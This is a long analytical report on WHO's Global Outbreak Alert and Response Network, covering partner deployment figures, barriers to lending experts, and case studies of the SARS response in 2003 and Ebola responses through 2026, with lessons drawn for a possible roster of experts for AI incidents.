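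Borrowing staff avoids employing experts through years when they aren't needed, but the people deployed are often new to the work. The region's 408 deployments involved 349 people, and only 40 of them went more than once, at most six times. Some may also have been on missions the data don't cover, for example in Africa, so these figures may overstate their inexperience. Even so, organisers who rely on volunteers from hundreds of institutions can't expect to send the same practised team each time.

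### A few partners do most of the lending

Sixty-four partners took part in the 408 deployments, but the five largest contributors supplied 157 of them, or 38%. Twenty partners sent only one person each in almost 25 years. The top two countries were Australia, with 95 deployments, and Japan, with 47, together more than a third of the total.

WHO itself is on the list of partners. Its regional office in Manila was the largest single contributor, with 39 deployments, and the GOARN secretariat in Geneva added 24. Including a few from elsewhere in the organization, WHO accounts for 69 deployments, about one in six. GOARN therefore relies on permanent staff more than its structure suggests.

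Even in Australia, only 15 of the 25 partners had sent an expert by February 2024, though 18 had offered at least one, according to the meeting report in the Western Pacific Surveillance and Response Journal. South Korea has a strong public health system, but its three partners had sent nobody through GOARN in 15 years. They made two offers during an outbreak in Uganda in 2022. The country has helped in other ways, for instance by lending WHO a staff member for a year to screen candidates and assess alerts. That work is necessary, but a planner who counts Korean experts as available for the field would have no record of GOARN deployments to support that assumption.

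The skills deployed are also concentrated. Half of the 408 deployments were in epidemiology and surveillance, and another 53 were in laboratory work. GOARN has therefore had much more practice at finding epidemiologists than at finding, say, engineers. This doesn't prove that other skills were scarce, because the figures cover the help that countries asked for and received.

CDC is the largest contributor worldwide outside WHO. By about 2022, it had sent experts to 61 responses on 842 deployments, nearly a quarter of the 3,500 it counts for the whole network. Its share in the Western Pacific data is only 9%, so those data understate how much GOARN has depended on one American agency.

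### What stops partners from lending staff

The best evidence comes from *Outbreak response capacity of the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network* (Parry, Campbell and colleagues, 2024), a study of partners in WHO's Western Pacific and South-East Asia regions. In May 2022, the researchers held two online discussions with 66 people from institutions in the Western Pacific. They used these discussions to write a survey, which they sent in July to the focal points of all 85 partners in the two regions. Each institution could reply once, and 47 did.

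Only 21 of the 47 partners that answered the survey had ever deployed anyone with GOARN, and 19 said they could send someone immediately if asked. The true proportions are probably lower, because institutions that are less interested in the network are less likely to answer a survey about it. If none of the 38 that did not reply had ever sent anyone, the share of partners with deployment experience would fall from 45% to 25%.

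Respondents mentioned money, contracts and slow approval by their own institutions. They had too few trained people, who also had families, routine work and emergencies at home. Some found the requested missions too long. Parry and colleagues took these answers from open-ended questions and don't say how many partners gave each one, so the study doesn't show whether money matters more than staff shortages. A designer would need to know this before deciding whether to spend on salaries or training.

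The answers about support for staff are more worrying. When asked what they did to help staff deploy, 18 of the 47 partners mentioned continued pay, only nine mentioned cover, and 14 had no measures. The article is a little unclear, because its text describes these as measures that partners thought important, while its table lists them as measures in use. If the table is right, many partners haven't prepared to meet their side of the arrangement. Those that have never sent anyone may not have had to consider it yet.

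Cover for an expert's regular job is probably the hardest part to arrange. A university can keep paying a lecturer who leaves for six weeks in term time, but it can't easily hire a replacement at two days' notice. Colleagues therefore end up doing the work, and they may be less willing the second time. A roster could reduce this burden by paying for cover directly, perhaps through a fund that small institutions could draw on. The partners in the study suggested financial subsidies.

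They also suggested pairing inexperienced staff with people who have been on missions before. This would help with the shortage of trained experts, though each pair would need lodging and transport for two people. Thirty-one of the 47 were interested in supporting a response remotely, which avoids several of the obstacles. But expressing interest is easy, and the survey didn't ask partners to commit any staff to remote work.

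### The pool in 2026

GOARN is now part of the Global Health Emergency Corps, a WHO framework for helping countries build emergency workforces that can work together, and for putting their leaders in touch before a crisis. The Corps isn't a standing force. GOARN contributes its training and its system for sending experts abroad, alongside the separate emergency medical teams that treat patients. The Corps may eventually give GOARN more people to borrow, but it doesn't change who pays them.

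Money has become a more serious problem for WHO itself. In May 2025, its member states approved a budget of US$4.2 billion for 2026–27, about a fifth less than WHO had originally proposed. GOARN is cheap, but WHO still has to buy the experts' tickets, insure them and employ the staff who match them to requests. Cuts to this spending could leave willing experts at home even if the number of partners stayed the same.

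The budget fell partly because the United States, long WHO's largest donor, decided to leave. Its withdrawal took effect in January 2026. California, Illinois, New York State and New York City then joined GOARN, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO welcomes US states to its global disease outbreaks network*. Hawaii's health department has also joined, Big Island Now reports. They could join because GOARN's members are institutions and not governments. Membership of this kind can help protect any network that depends on experts from a country whose foreign policy may change.

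Experts quoted in Devex's *What's behind US states joining WHO's outbreak response system* regard the states' decision to join GOARN as largely symbolic, though they see practical benefits for both sides. The new members seem unlikely to replace CDC soon, given its 842 deployments and long experience abroad. It is unclear whether CDC still lends staff through GOARN. If it has stopped, the network has lost its largest outside contributor, even though it has gained new partners.

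In the Western Pacific, GOARN's partners far outnumber the experts they help deploy. The region had 77 partners at the end of 2024 and 94 by August 2026. At the partners' annual meeting in South Korea that September, WHO reported that they had supported nine experts on six missions so far that year, including a measles outbreak in Viet Nam and an HIV outbreak in Fiji. That is about one expert for every ten partners. The low figure could reflect few requests or a shortage of willing experts, and WHO didn't say how many requests went unfilled.

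Participants at the meeting also identified three priority areas in which the region lacks skills: water, sanitation and environmental health; biological, nuclear and radiological emergencies; and cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure, including hospital networks. After 26 years of recruiting, GOARN's partners in this region still see digital expertise as a gap, so an AI roster would have to find most of its technical people elsewhere.

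## SARS in 2003: fast shared science and a delayed invitation

GOARN faced its first large test in March 2003, nearly three years after its founding. Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new kind of pneumonia, was spreading along air routes out of southern China. It infected 8,098 people and killed 774, about one in ten, according to GAO's *Emerging Infectious Diseases* (2004), a review of the response for the US Congress.

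The network's earlier missions had mostly dealt with isolated outbreaks of known diseases such as cholera and Ebola. The cause of SARS was unknown at first, and until April China kept WHO's experts out of the province where the outbreak began.

### From Foshan to the global alert

The first known patient fell ill in Foshan, a city in Guangdong province, in mid-November 2002. Later that month, the news-scanning software that WHO and Canada had introduced picked up Chinese reports of an influenza outbreak. Heymann and Rodier (2004) recall in *Global Surveillance, National Surveillance, and SARS* that WHO asked China about the reports on 5 and 11 December. China replied that its laboratories had examined 23 influenza samples and found a familiar type in all but one, and that the number of cases was normal for the season. Investigators later concluded that Guangdong probably had outbreaks of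 influenza and SARS at the same time, so the reply may have been an honest account of the influenza outbreak.

By January, health officials in Guangdong knew of an unusual pneumonia in the province. On 27 January, experts sent the provincial health bureau a report they had marked "top secret", and for three days nobody authorized to open it was available. *The SARS Epidemic and Its Aftermath in China* (2004), a political analysis published by the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, explains that an infectious disease was a state secret in China until the health ministry announced it. Officials in Hong Kong, just across the border, didn't know about the report.

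On 10 February, WHO's Beijing office received an email about a disease in Guangdong that had supposedly killed more than 100 people. The ministry reported 300 cases and five deaths the next day, and soon added that the outbreak was coming under control.

Later that month, a doctor from Guangdong's capital took the virus to the Metropole Hotel in Hong Kong. Guests from his floor then started outbreaks in Toronto, Singapore and Hanoi, according to a WHO bulletin (2003). On 28 February, Vietnamese staff in Hanoi asked Carlo Urbani, a WHO doctor already in the country, for help. He realised that the disease was probably new and highly infectious, and quickly gave WHO a crucial warning before GOARN had sent anyone. Urbani caught the disease himself and died, as *Potential Maternal and Infant Outcomes from Coronavirus 2019-nCoV (SARS-CoV-2) Infecting Pregnant Women* (2020) recounts.

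WHO knew of only 55 cases when it issued its first global alert on 12 March, according to its *Disease Outbreak News* (2003). By mid-March, GOARN teams in Hanoi and Hong Kong were collecting information about patients. Other teams went to Singapore and, later, mainland China.

The table lists the international response alongside events in China. Most dates come from GAO and the Institute of Medicine's *The Public Health Response to SARS* (2004).

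| Date (2003) | International response | Events in China |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March | WHO issues its first global alert | |
| 15 March | WHO names the disease and publishes a case definition | State media may not report WHO's warning |
| 22–25 March | | A WHO team arrives in Beijing |
| 2 April | WHO advises people to postpone travel to Hong Kong and Guangdong | The government lets the team visit Guangdong |
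| 3 April | | The team starts work there; the health minister says Beijing has had 12 cases |
| 9 April | | *Time* publishes a surgeon's claim of a cover-up in Beijing |
| 16 April | Laboratories confirm the cause | WHO's team publicly criticises the reporting of cases |
| 17 April | | Party leaders order accurate reporting |
| 20 April | | The ministry admits to 339 more cases in Beijing; the minister and the mayor lose their posts |
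| Early May | The world outbreak peaks at hundreds of new cases a week | |
| 24 June | WHO lifts its advice against travel to Beijing | |
| 5 July | WHO declares SARS contained | |

### 115 experts or 78?

GAO reports that WHO sent 115 specialists through GOARN, from 26 institutions in 17 countries. WHO's regional office in Manila helped deploy another 80. Governments mostly asked for senior people. WHO got teams into the field within 48 hours of a request, much faster than the UK team reached Équateur in 2018, perhaps because Hong Kong and Hanoi are easier to reach.

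GOARN's own database, which Salmon and Effler used, lists only 78 deployments for SARS, 37 fewer than the 115 experts. Missing CDC records could explain the whole gap. GAO attributes about two thirds of the 115 experts to CDC, or roughly 77 people, and the Institute of Medicine counts 84. But the database lists only 38 CDC deployments to the region for all emergencies from 2000 to 2024, so at least 39 CDC experts seem to be missing.

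Differences in definition may also have contributed. CDC sent 30 experts to Taiwan, but the database shows no deployments there. GAO describes that mission as direct help from CDC, so it's unclear whether GAO's count of 115 includes any of the 30. GAO's figure is better for SARS because its staff interviewed the people involved within a year. GOARN's database probably undercounts its early work, so some of the long-run averages based on it are probably a little low.

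Even 115 experts were hard to find. WHO officials in China told GAO that they couldn't get enough experienced epidemiologists and hospital infection specialists through GOARN and had to look elsewhere. A senior CDC official said that the agency might not have been able to lend so many people if the United States had had many cases. Although GOARN had partners around the world, its largest operation until then depended on one agency in a country with few SARS cases.

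The staff requests also confused some partners because GOARN, the Manila office and WHO's country offices each sent them with little coordination. A new roster could avoid this fairly easily by sending every request through one desk.

### Three networks that met online

WHO also set up three groups of specialists who worked together remotely, one for laboratories, one for clinicians and one for epidemiologists. They shared information on a secure website and by teleconference.

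The laboratory network began in mid-March with 11 laboratories in nine countries. GAO counts 13, so two may have joined later. Hong Kong took part but mainland China did not, according to Walgate's timeline in *The Scientist*. WHO modelled the group on its influenza network and used some of the same laboratories, which had been cooperating for decades. These relationships probably explain much of the group's speed. AI laboratories working together for the first time in an emergency would not have such relationships.

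The laboratories held a teleconference every day, so each could drop a possible cause as soon as another had ruled it out. This helped because most results were negative. By 18 March the laboratories had eliminated 250 candidates. False leads included a different respiratory virus, which one laboratory isolated on 17 March and whose importance was still unclear months later.

Three laboratories, in Hong Kong, Germany and Atlanta, then isolated a new coronavirus almost simultaneously. A patient can carry a virus harmlessly, so finding it in sick people did not prove that it caused their illness. *SARS, the First Pandemic of the 21st Century* (LeDuc and Barry, 2004) describes further evidence from CDC, whose scientists found the virus's genetic sequences in specimens from SARS patients and showed that patients' immune systems had reacted to it. Contamination in any one laboratory was also an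 unlikely explanation, because the others had found the same virus.

The network confirmed the cause on 16 April, exactly a month after it began work, though WHO dates the confirmation to 17 April. The laboratories sequenced the whole genome shortly afterwards.

These laboratories would normally compete to publish first. Heymann told a US Senate committee on 7 April that SARS had produced unprecedented cooperation in medical research and that laboratories were sharing techniques they usually kept secret (U.S. Embassy in Tokyo, *U.N. Health Official Praises World Effort on SARS*). It probably helped that the collaboration was short and had a single, well-defined question.

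Events in China suggest why the sharing mattered. Chinese military researchers identified the coronavirus as a possible cause in early March, several weeks before the network proved it. One of the scientists involved told GAO that they had orders to defer to the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention, which had wrongly blamed a bacterium. They couldn't tell WHO either, because only the health ministry was allowed to contact it. The Chinese centre was also the only legal holder of virus samples. Its chief virologist had announced that a bacterium was the cause after examining just two of them, while researchers from other institutions travelled to Guangdong for samples and returned with none. China had the most patients and at least one capable laboratory, but no way for one research group to correct another.

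The other two networks have received less attention. In one, more than 50 clinicians in 14 countries helped define what counted as a SARS case and wrote guidelines for protecting hospital staff. In the other, 32 epidemiologists from 11 institutions studied how the disease spread. WHO drew on all three networks for more than 20 sets of guidance.

This clinical and epidemiological work may have done more to stop the outbreak than the discovery of the virus. Doctors still had no vaccine or specific treatment after the virus was identified, and the first tests often missed it early in an illness, when a result would have been most useful. Hospitals could isolate patients based on symptoms and known contacts without waiting for laboratory results.

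An AI roster could copy the virtual networks more easily than the field teams, because much of the evidence in an AI incident is digital. If the developer released the logs, several institutes could examine them in parallel and compare findings every day.

### Waiting for Guangdong

WHO had no power to enter China without an invitation. The team sent to investigate reached Beijing between 22 and 25 March; the Institute of Medicine's political analysis implies both dates in different passages. Chinese officials then kept the team in Beijing until 2 April, fifty days after the ministry had first reported the outbreak to WHO.

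After meeting the health minister in Beijing on 28 March, WHO officials determined that the pneumonia in Guangdong was SARS and had begun in November. But they were relying on what the ministry chose to tell them.

WHO reported that the team had full access to every hospital and institute it asked to see in Guangdong. *Role of China in the Quest to Define and Control Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome* (Breiman, Evans and colleagues, 2003) gives the team's own account. Local investigators had kept detailed records of patients' symptoms and activities. More than a third of the early patients had handled, sold or cooked animals for food, a strong clue to the origin of the virus. The team also heard that stored specimens from many patients had yet to undergo further tests.

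According to the province's figures, new cases had peaked in mid-February, about seven weeks before the visitors arrived, and had fallen every week since. The visitors could learn a great deal that was useful elsewhere, but little of the outbreak was left to contain in Guangdong.

An earlier visit might have helped Hong Kong, but so would a copy of the January report, which told Guangdong's hospitals about the disease and how to control it. Hong Kong's hospitals needed that warning before the doctor from Guangdong arrived, and China could have sent it without admitting a foreign team. In the terms used earlier, the first failure was in notification, and sending a team of experts is a slow way to correct that.

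Beijing was harder to investigate. A week after the team gained access to Guangdong, the government still hadn't approved its requests to visit hospitals in the capital, according to PBS (2003). One difficulty was that the army ran 16 of the city's 175 hospitals and withheld their SARS figures even from the health ministry. In many countries, a ministry that wanted to help investigate an AI incident on a military network would likewise be unable to open the records, because it wouldn't control them.

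WHO's experts finally saw two military hospitals in mid-April. The Los Angeles Times' *China Is Faulted on SARS* reports that they couldn't release the details without permission from the defence ministry. They still called the surgeon's allegations of a cover-up "very credible" and told the government that the international community did not trust its figures.

It is hard to say which pressure changed the government's policy. About 41% of city residents in China had already heard of the disease through unofficial channels such as text messages and the internet. The surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, had accused the minister of lying. The US ambassador had pressed for access in March, and a *Wall Street Journal* editorial had urged other countries to suspend travel links with China. PBS reported at the time that WHO's travel advice and the permission to visit Guangdong came on the same day. GAO jointly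 credits WHO, the US government and the international media.

The decisive step came on 17 April, when the Politburo Standing Committee met and warned officials against hiding cases, a day after WHO's team had publicly expressed "strong concern" about the reporting of cases. The timing suggests the team had some influence, but Jiang's claims had been public for eight days by then, and the epidemic in Beijing was becoming impossible to hide.

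Any influence the team had came from its willingness to criticise its host in public, which GOARN's confidentiality rules normally discourage. An AI roster would face the same conflict, because experts who must always stay silent to remain welcome can end up making false figures seem credible. The terms of a mission could at least let its members say publicly which sites they asked to visit and whether they were admitted.

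### How much of the containment was GOARN's?

GOARN's field teams probably deserve only a small part of the credit for containing SARS. WHO's alerts and the online networks deserve more, but hospitals and public health authorities in the affected places did most of the work.

SARS was unusually easy to stop by isolating the sick, because people without symptoms rarely, if ever, passed the virus on. Suppose, hypothetically, that each patient would infect three others without intervention, and that a tenth of those infections happened before symptoms appeared. If hospitals isolated everyone at the first symptom, each patient would infect 0.3 others on average, and the outbreak would die out. But if half of the infections happened before symptoms, the same isolation would leave an average of 1.5, and the outbreak would keep growing. Isolating the sick is enough on its own only if the average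 number of infections per patient, multiplied by the share that occurs before symptoms, is below one.

Hospitals can't isolate every patient immediately, so authorities also traced patients' contacts and tried to get people into hospital sooner. These old methods need a lot of local staff. Beijing alone had quarantined 18,000 people by 7 May. *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome, Beijing, 2003* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2004) describes a campaign of early detection, isolation, contact tracing and designated SARS hospitals in a city with 2,521 probable cases. Fewer than 200 visiting experts, spread across several countries, could advise on such a campaign but not carry it out.

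Comparing places supports the same conclusion. Singapore broke its chain of infection quickly by isolating patients and tracing their contacts. Salmon and Effler's data include only five deployments to Singapore in almost 25 years, so it had little outside help even if all five were for SARS and the records miss a few more. In Guangdong, cases fell for weeks before any foreign team arrived. Breiman and colleagues could not fully explain the fall, but thought getting patients into hospital sooner had probably helped.

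Viet Nam is a better case for GOARN. It accepted help early, and the outbreak there stayed small. GAO suggests this cooperation may have made the outbreak less severe. But Viet Nam also isolated patients soon after the first case, and nobody can separate the effects of the visitors' advice from those of the Vietnamese hospital staff's work.

Taiwan is the clearest example of foreign advice changing a response. Because Taiwan isn't a WHO member, WHO passed its request for help to CDC. Taiwanese officials were reviewing each case so slowly that a large backlog had built up. CDC's experts persuaded them to sort patients into "suspect" and "probable" cases, so that hospitals could isolate suspected patients without waiting for a final decision. Senior officials on both sides told GAO that this reduced transmission. They were judging their own work, but their explanation is plausible, and it shows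 that a few experts can be useful if they find the step that is delaying everyone else.

WHO's global alerts may have done more good than any of the teams. The virus probably reached about 30 countries, but only eight places reported more than ten probable cases. Several of the worst outbreaks, including those in Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto, began before the alerts, when hospitals did not know what they were treating. The alerts may therefore have protected countries that received their first patients later. Luck is another possible explanation, because most SARS patients infected few others while a small number of "super-spreaders" infected many. A country could receive several patients and escape an outbreak even with poor precautions.

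In its comments on a draft of GAO's review, WHO wanted Asian governments to get more credit for the depth and intensity of their efforts. The Institute of Medicine's participants could not say how much each control measure had contributed. WHO officials told GAO that GOARN moved from one emergency to the next and lacked the time and money to review what had worked.

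## Ebola from 2014 to 2026: when an epidemic outgrows the roster

During SARS, foreign experts mostly advised health systems that could do the work themselves. GOARN's hardest Ebola missions were in West Africa from 2014 and in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo from 2018 and again from May 2026. Both regions had far fewer hospitals and staff for its experts to advise.

Ebola spreads through contact with the body fluids of people who are ill or have died from it, and infected people don't pass it on before they have symptoms. Responders have to find and isolate each patient quickly, monitor the patient's contacts for 21 days, and bury the dead safely. These tasks are fairly simple, but a large epidemic requires thousands of people who know the area and can keep working for months.

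### West Africa: a team that went home too early

The West African epidemic began in a village in Guinea in December 2013, and laboratories identified the virus in March 2014. GOARN responded quickly at first, and its experts began arriving in Guinea within days, before the end of the month. They included laboratory teams, who tested samples in the capital and near the village where the epidemic had started.

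In late April and May, new cases in Guinea fell, and many responders thought the outbreak was nearly over. Experts went home when their missions ended, and WHO didn't replace all of them. The leader of CDC's first team left in early May. Meanwhile, some families were hiding sick relatives from responders, and the virus was crossing into Sierra Leone, which confirmed its first case on 25 May.

The usual length of a GOARN mission probably made this worse. Experts who arrive at the end of March for four to six weeks are due home between late April and mid-May. In Guinea, case numbers were falling at that point, so WHO had the least reason to look for replacements. But the country was still far from the 42 days without a new case that mark the end of an Ebola outbreak. Roster managers could avoid this mistake by setting the conditions for withdrawal before anyone travels.

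WHO declared an international emergency on 8 August, when it knew of nearly 1,800 cases. The final count was more than 28,600 cases and 11,300 deaths, almost all in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone.

By WHO's count, GOARN sent 895 experts, about a quarter of its deployments up to the end of 2024. They included doctors, nurses, infection control specialists, epidemiologists, laboratory scientists, logisticians and anthropologists. If they stayed for GOARN's long-run average of 33 days, roughly 40 people were deployed at a time, on average, across three countries over two years. There must have been more at the peak, but hardly enough to run even a few large treatment centres.

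The shortage was worst in treatment. In Monrovia, Liberia's capital, an MSF centre could at one point open for only half an hour each morning, to fill the beds of patients who had died overnight. GOARN had always been best at finding epidemiologists. The foreign medical teams that WHO could call on had mostly prepared for earthquakes and injuries, and few had treated Ebola.

Clinicians also had good reasons to hesitate. More than 800 local health workers caught Ebola and over 500 of them died. Foreign volunteers couldn't be sure that anyone would fly them out if they fell ill, airlines were suspending flights, and some American states quarantined people who came back. Cuba sent 256 health workers in the autumn, and the British and American militaries built treatment centres. Some of this help came too late to matter much. The 11 centres the US military built in Liberia treated only 28 Ebola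 patients in total, because the epidemic there was already shrinking when most of them opened.

### What the reviews of 2015 found

Two panels reviewed the response in 2015. WHO's Ebola Interim Assessment Panel, led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam in Britain, reported in July that WHO had neither the capacity nor the culture to run a full emergency response. Experienced staff had sent warnings from about May 2014, and the panel found no good justification for waiting until August to declare an emergency. It still thought WHO should lead in future outbreaks, with more money and a dedicated emergency centre.

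The second panel, convened by Harvard University and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, published its findings in *The Lancet* in November. It accused WHO of failures in technical judgement and political leadership, because WHO didn't call for large-scale help even after the outbreak had clearly overwhelmed governments and charities.

Neither panel treated GOARN as the main cause of the disaster. This seems fair, though the network did have faults. It had too few clinicians and could not guarantee a replacement for each expert who left. It also could not raise the alarm independently, since WHO decided how large a response to request.

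WHO's leadership was responsible for the delay. The Associated Press reported in March 2015, from internal emails and documents, that in June 2014 senior officials had discussed declaring an emergency but held back, partly because they feared angering the affected countries. According to an internal WHO draft leaked in October 2014, the head of its office in Guinea had refused to help a team of Ebola experts get visas. Adding partner institutions cannot fix this kind of obstruction by the coordinator's own staff.

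Guinea's government also made the response harder by playing down the outbreak at first. Guinea and its neighbours had very few doctors even before the epidemic, and some communities trusted neither the state nor the people who came with its officials. In September 2014, villagers in Womey, in south-eastern Guinea, killed eight members of a delegation that had come to teach them about Ebola.

Donors and other governments share the blame. WHO's budget for outbreaks and crises had fallen from US$469 million in 2012–13 to US$228 million in 2014–15. Almost a quarter of WHO's member states then imposed travel bans or other restrictions that WHO had not recommended, which made it harder to move responders and supplies.

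A larger GOARN team might have stopped the epidemic in May 2014, when there were few patients and the main task was tracing contacts on both sides of a border. By August it was too late for that. A roster is most valuable while an incident still looks small, which is also when it's hardest to persuade anyone to keep funding it.

### Four repairs

WHO's member states approved a new Health Emergencies Programme in May 2016. It gave emergency staff in Geneva, the regional offices and the country offices a single chain of command and a single budget. WHO had also set up a contingency fund in 2015 so that it could pay for the first days of an emergency response without waiting for donors. These changes dealt with the worst faults of 2014, though the fund still depended on voluntary contributions.

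GOARN's own plan, GOARN 2.0, aimed to recruit more partners in the regions where outbreaks happen, give partners a larger role in detecting and assessing outbreaks, and send people faster. Its most visible part is the tiered training that the partners agreed on in 2016. Employers still decided whom to release, so GOARN 2.0 didn't guarantee replacements for people who went home.

Some governments built their own teams. Britain set up its rapid support team in 2016 with people whose job is to deploy, so it doesn't have to persuade a hospital to release them. Visa and transport problems can still delay the team, as they did in 2018.

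The emergency medical teams come closest to filling the gap in treatment. WHO checks these teams of doctors, nurses and support staff against minimum standards in advance, and expects them to bring their own shelter, power and supplies. Each team can run a ward, which a single epidemiologist cannot. Many of the teams are national. WHO's *Ready when the call comes* describes a Ugandan doctor, Allan Mugarura, who had just finished a night shift on 15 May 2026 when his country's team called him to work on an Ebola outbreak, and who left that night.

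### North Kivu: where experts could not go

The Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an Ebola outbreak in its eastern province of North Kivu on 1 August 2018. The outbreak lasted almost two years, with 3,317 confirmed cases and 2,287 deaths.

This response was much better than the one in West Africa. WHO's staff arrived within days, and teams gave an effective vaccine to more than 300,000 people. WHO deployed over 1,500 people during the epidemic, alongside some 16,000 local responders. The epidemic was about an eighth the size of the West African one. The repairs probably helped, but the vaccine makes it hard to say how much.

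Dozens of armed groups operated in the area, and violence limited where experts could work. In February 2019, attackers set fire to treatment centres in Katwa and Butembo, and MSF withdrew its staff from both. In April, gunmen killed Richard Mouzoko, a Cameroonian epidemiologist deployed by WHO, at a hospital in Butembo. After serious attacks, teams suspended contact tracing and vaccination for days at a time, so the virus could spread unnoticed.

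The US government had already pulled CDC's experts out of the worst-affected area in 2018, after a few weeks, because it considered the area too dangerous. They kept advising from safer cities. CDC had more experience of Ebola than almost anyone, but its experts couldn't visit most of the patients. A lender's government can therefore restrict where the lender's staff work even after a mission has begun.

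Some of the hostility was political. In December 2018, the authorities cited Ebola when they postponed the presidential vote in Beni and Butembo, where the opposition was strong, and many residents concluded that the epidemic was a pretext. GOARN's experts work under the health ministry, so people who distrust the government have a reason to distrust them too. A network that works by invitation cannot easily avoid this, but its experts can at least ask local leaders what people believe about the response before they start work.

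### Abuse by responders

In September 2020, journalists from The New Humanitarian and the Thomson Reuters Foundation reported that more than 50 women had accused aid workers in the North Kivu response of sexual exploitation and abuse. A year later, an independent commission appointed by WHO confirmed the pattern and identified 83 alleged perpetrators, at least 21 of whom had worked for WHO. Many of the women said men had demanded sex in return for a job in the response, and nine accused men of rape.

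According to the commission, most of the accused were Congolese workers on temporary contracts, though some were foreigners. Vetting the people on an international roster would therefore have prevented only part of the abuse. The commission also blamed WHO for structural failures. Managers hired quickly and without open competition, and victims had no safe and simple way to complain. WHO began training staff to prevent abuse only in late 2019, more than a year into the epidemic.

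Misconduct is harder to handle because GOARN borrows its experts from other employers. WHO can end an expert's one-dollar contract, but the expert then returns to a salaried job at home. Unless WHO tells the employer what happened, the same person may go on another mission for a different organization. A roster's agreement with its partners should specify who investigates complaints, who learns the result and who can remove someone from the roster. It should also require employers to disclose any past findings of misconduct against an expert before nominating them.

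Even when employers are honest, vetting can't identify people whom nobody has reported yet. A complaints office outside the response team's chain of command would probably do more good. An AI roster would need one too, since its experts would handle private data and security weaknesses that they could misuse.

WHO has since taken abuse prevention more seriously. By late August 2026, its teams in the current Ebola response had briefed 396 people and spoken to 962 community members about it. However, more than three months after the outbreak began, WHO was still finalising its prevention plan and reported gaps in many of the affected areas.

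### The Bundibugyo epidemic of 2026

The current epidemic began in Ituri, the province north of North Kivu. Its cause is Bundibugyo virus, a less common relative of the virus behind the West African and North Kivu epidemics. The first known patient, a health worker, fell ill around 24 April, according to WHO (2026). On 5 May, WHO heard that four health workers in the mining area of Mongbwalu had died within four days.

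The first 20 samples tested negative because the provincial laboratory used a standard test for the more common virus. The national laboratory in Kinshasa identified the virus responsible on 15 May. By then the authorities already knew of 246 suspected cases and 80 deaths. WHO calls the delay a four-week gap in detection, although the dates it gives are only about three weeks apart.

WHO moved faster this time, declaring an international emergency within two days of the laboratory result, compared with four and a half months in 2014. By 18 May, the health ministry and WHO had sent 38 experts from Kinshasa to Bunia, Ituri's capital, but the epidemic still grew.

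The figures below come from WHO's weekly reports and its bulletin series *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). The last column is the average number of new confirmed cases per week since the row above.

| Date (2026) | Confirmed cases in the country | Deaths | New cases per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June | 515 | 91 | |
| 15 July | 2,124 | 828 | 289 |
| 30 July | 3,605 | 1,587 | 691 |
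| 23 August | 5,584 | 2,680 | 577 |
| 23 September | 7,890 | 3,799 | 521 |
| 6 October | 8,728 | 4,205 | 451 |
| 17 November | 11,613 | 5,678 | 481 |

Part of the jump in late July came from a batch of older cases that officials added to the total on 22 July. In a speech on 17 November, WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, gave slightly lower figures of more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths (WHO, 2026), presumably because he was using earlier data.

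Since August, the country has confirmed roughly 450 to 580 new cases a week. The response seems to have stopped the epidemic from accelerating, but hasn't brought it close to an end. By late August this was the second-largest Ebola outbreak on record. Kenya and Nigeria have since had cases too, though neither had reported new ones in WHO's latest bulletin.

### What GOARN contributed in 2026

WHO's *Weekly External Situation Report 15* (2026), with data to 23 August, lists GOARN among ten organisations and groups that were supplying experts, laboratory support, logistics and field operations. It omits how many experts GOARN had sent, what WHO had requested and how many requests went unfilled. WHO should publish this information, because without it partners can't tell whether the network is short of volunteers or has volunteers waiting for somewhere safe to work.

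Much of the help went through other channels. Uganda had about 50 experts in the Democratic Republic of the Congo by early July under an agreement between the two governments, according to allAfrica's *Ebola* (2026). That is more than GOARN's estimated average presence in all of West Africa. The Ugandan experts brought two mobile laboratories, Musenze reported in *Ebola* (2026). A neighbour has a direct interest in stopping the disease, and its experts can drive across the border. Experts from the EU's disease agency have worked with GOARN since 19 May, but from the headquarters of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) in Addis Ababa, as ECDC (2026) notes. They are more than 1,000 kilometres from Ituri, so they can help plan the regional response but can't trace contacts.

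WHO's *Bundibugyo Virus Disease Continental Preparedness and Response Plan* (2026) called for about US$319 million for the whole response between June and November. Under the earlier assumption about salaries, that is nearly ten times what employers paid for all of GOARN's fieldwork from 2000 to 2024.

### What has limited the response

Outside help has expanded the parts of the response that people can ship or build. The number of laboratories rose from two to 22 by late August. They could test more than 3,000 samples a day but received fewer than 500. About a third of the 1,308 patient beds were empty.

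Patients often didn't reach those beds. In the week to 23 August, 171 of the 302 deaths occurred outside Ebola treatment facilities. The proportion was slightly higher in the three weeks to mid-November, at 452 of 720. Each of these patients may have infected relatives, health workers or the people who prepared the body for burial. More laboratory scientists would do little to change this, because the laboratories already have spare capacity and the response is failing at an earlier step.

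Contact tracing has improved from a low level. WHO reported that in early June, teams in Ituri followed up only 43% of known contacts on a given day. By the end of July the figure was about 75%, and in the third week of August it averaged 88%, still short of the 95% target. These percentages cover only listed contacts, and the many deaths at home suggest that teams never heard about others.

The virus also keeps spreading to less prepared places. In July and August, confirmed cases in Mongbwalu fell from 223 in one three-week period to 50 in the next. Over the same periods, they more than doubled in Haut-Uélé, a province to the north-west, where none of the six health zones with cases had a standard Ebola treatment centre. There were empty beds elsewhere, but not enough ambulances to take patients to them.

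Insecurity is the greatest obstacle to expanding the response, according to WHO's November bulletin. By 12 August, WHO had recorded 12 attacks on health care and was checking others (WHO, 2026). In late November, fighting near a hospital in Ituri forced WHO staff and other responders to shelter in its maternity ward for more than 24 hours (allAfrica, *Heavy Fighting in Ituri Traps DR Congo Ebola Responders*, 2026). WHO updated its recommendations a few days later and put better security in the headline (WHO, 2026).

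The government can't grant access to areas it doesn't control. In August, the armed group M23 and its political allies announced limits on movement between their territory and government-held areas affected by Ebola. GOARN's rules are designed for a country where one national authority can invite a team and let it in. In eastern Congo, a team may need permission from several authorities, including some that the government regards as enemies.

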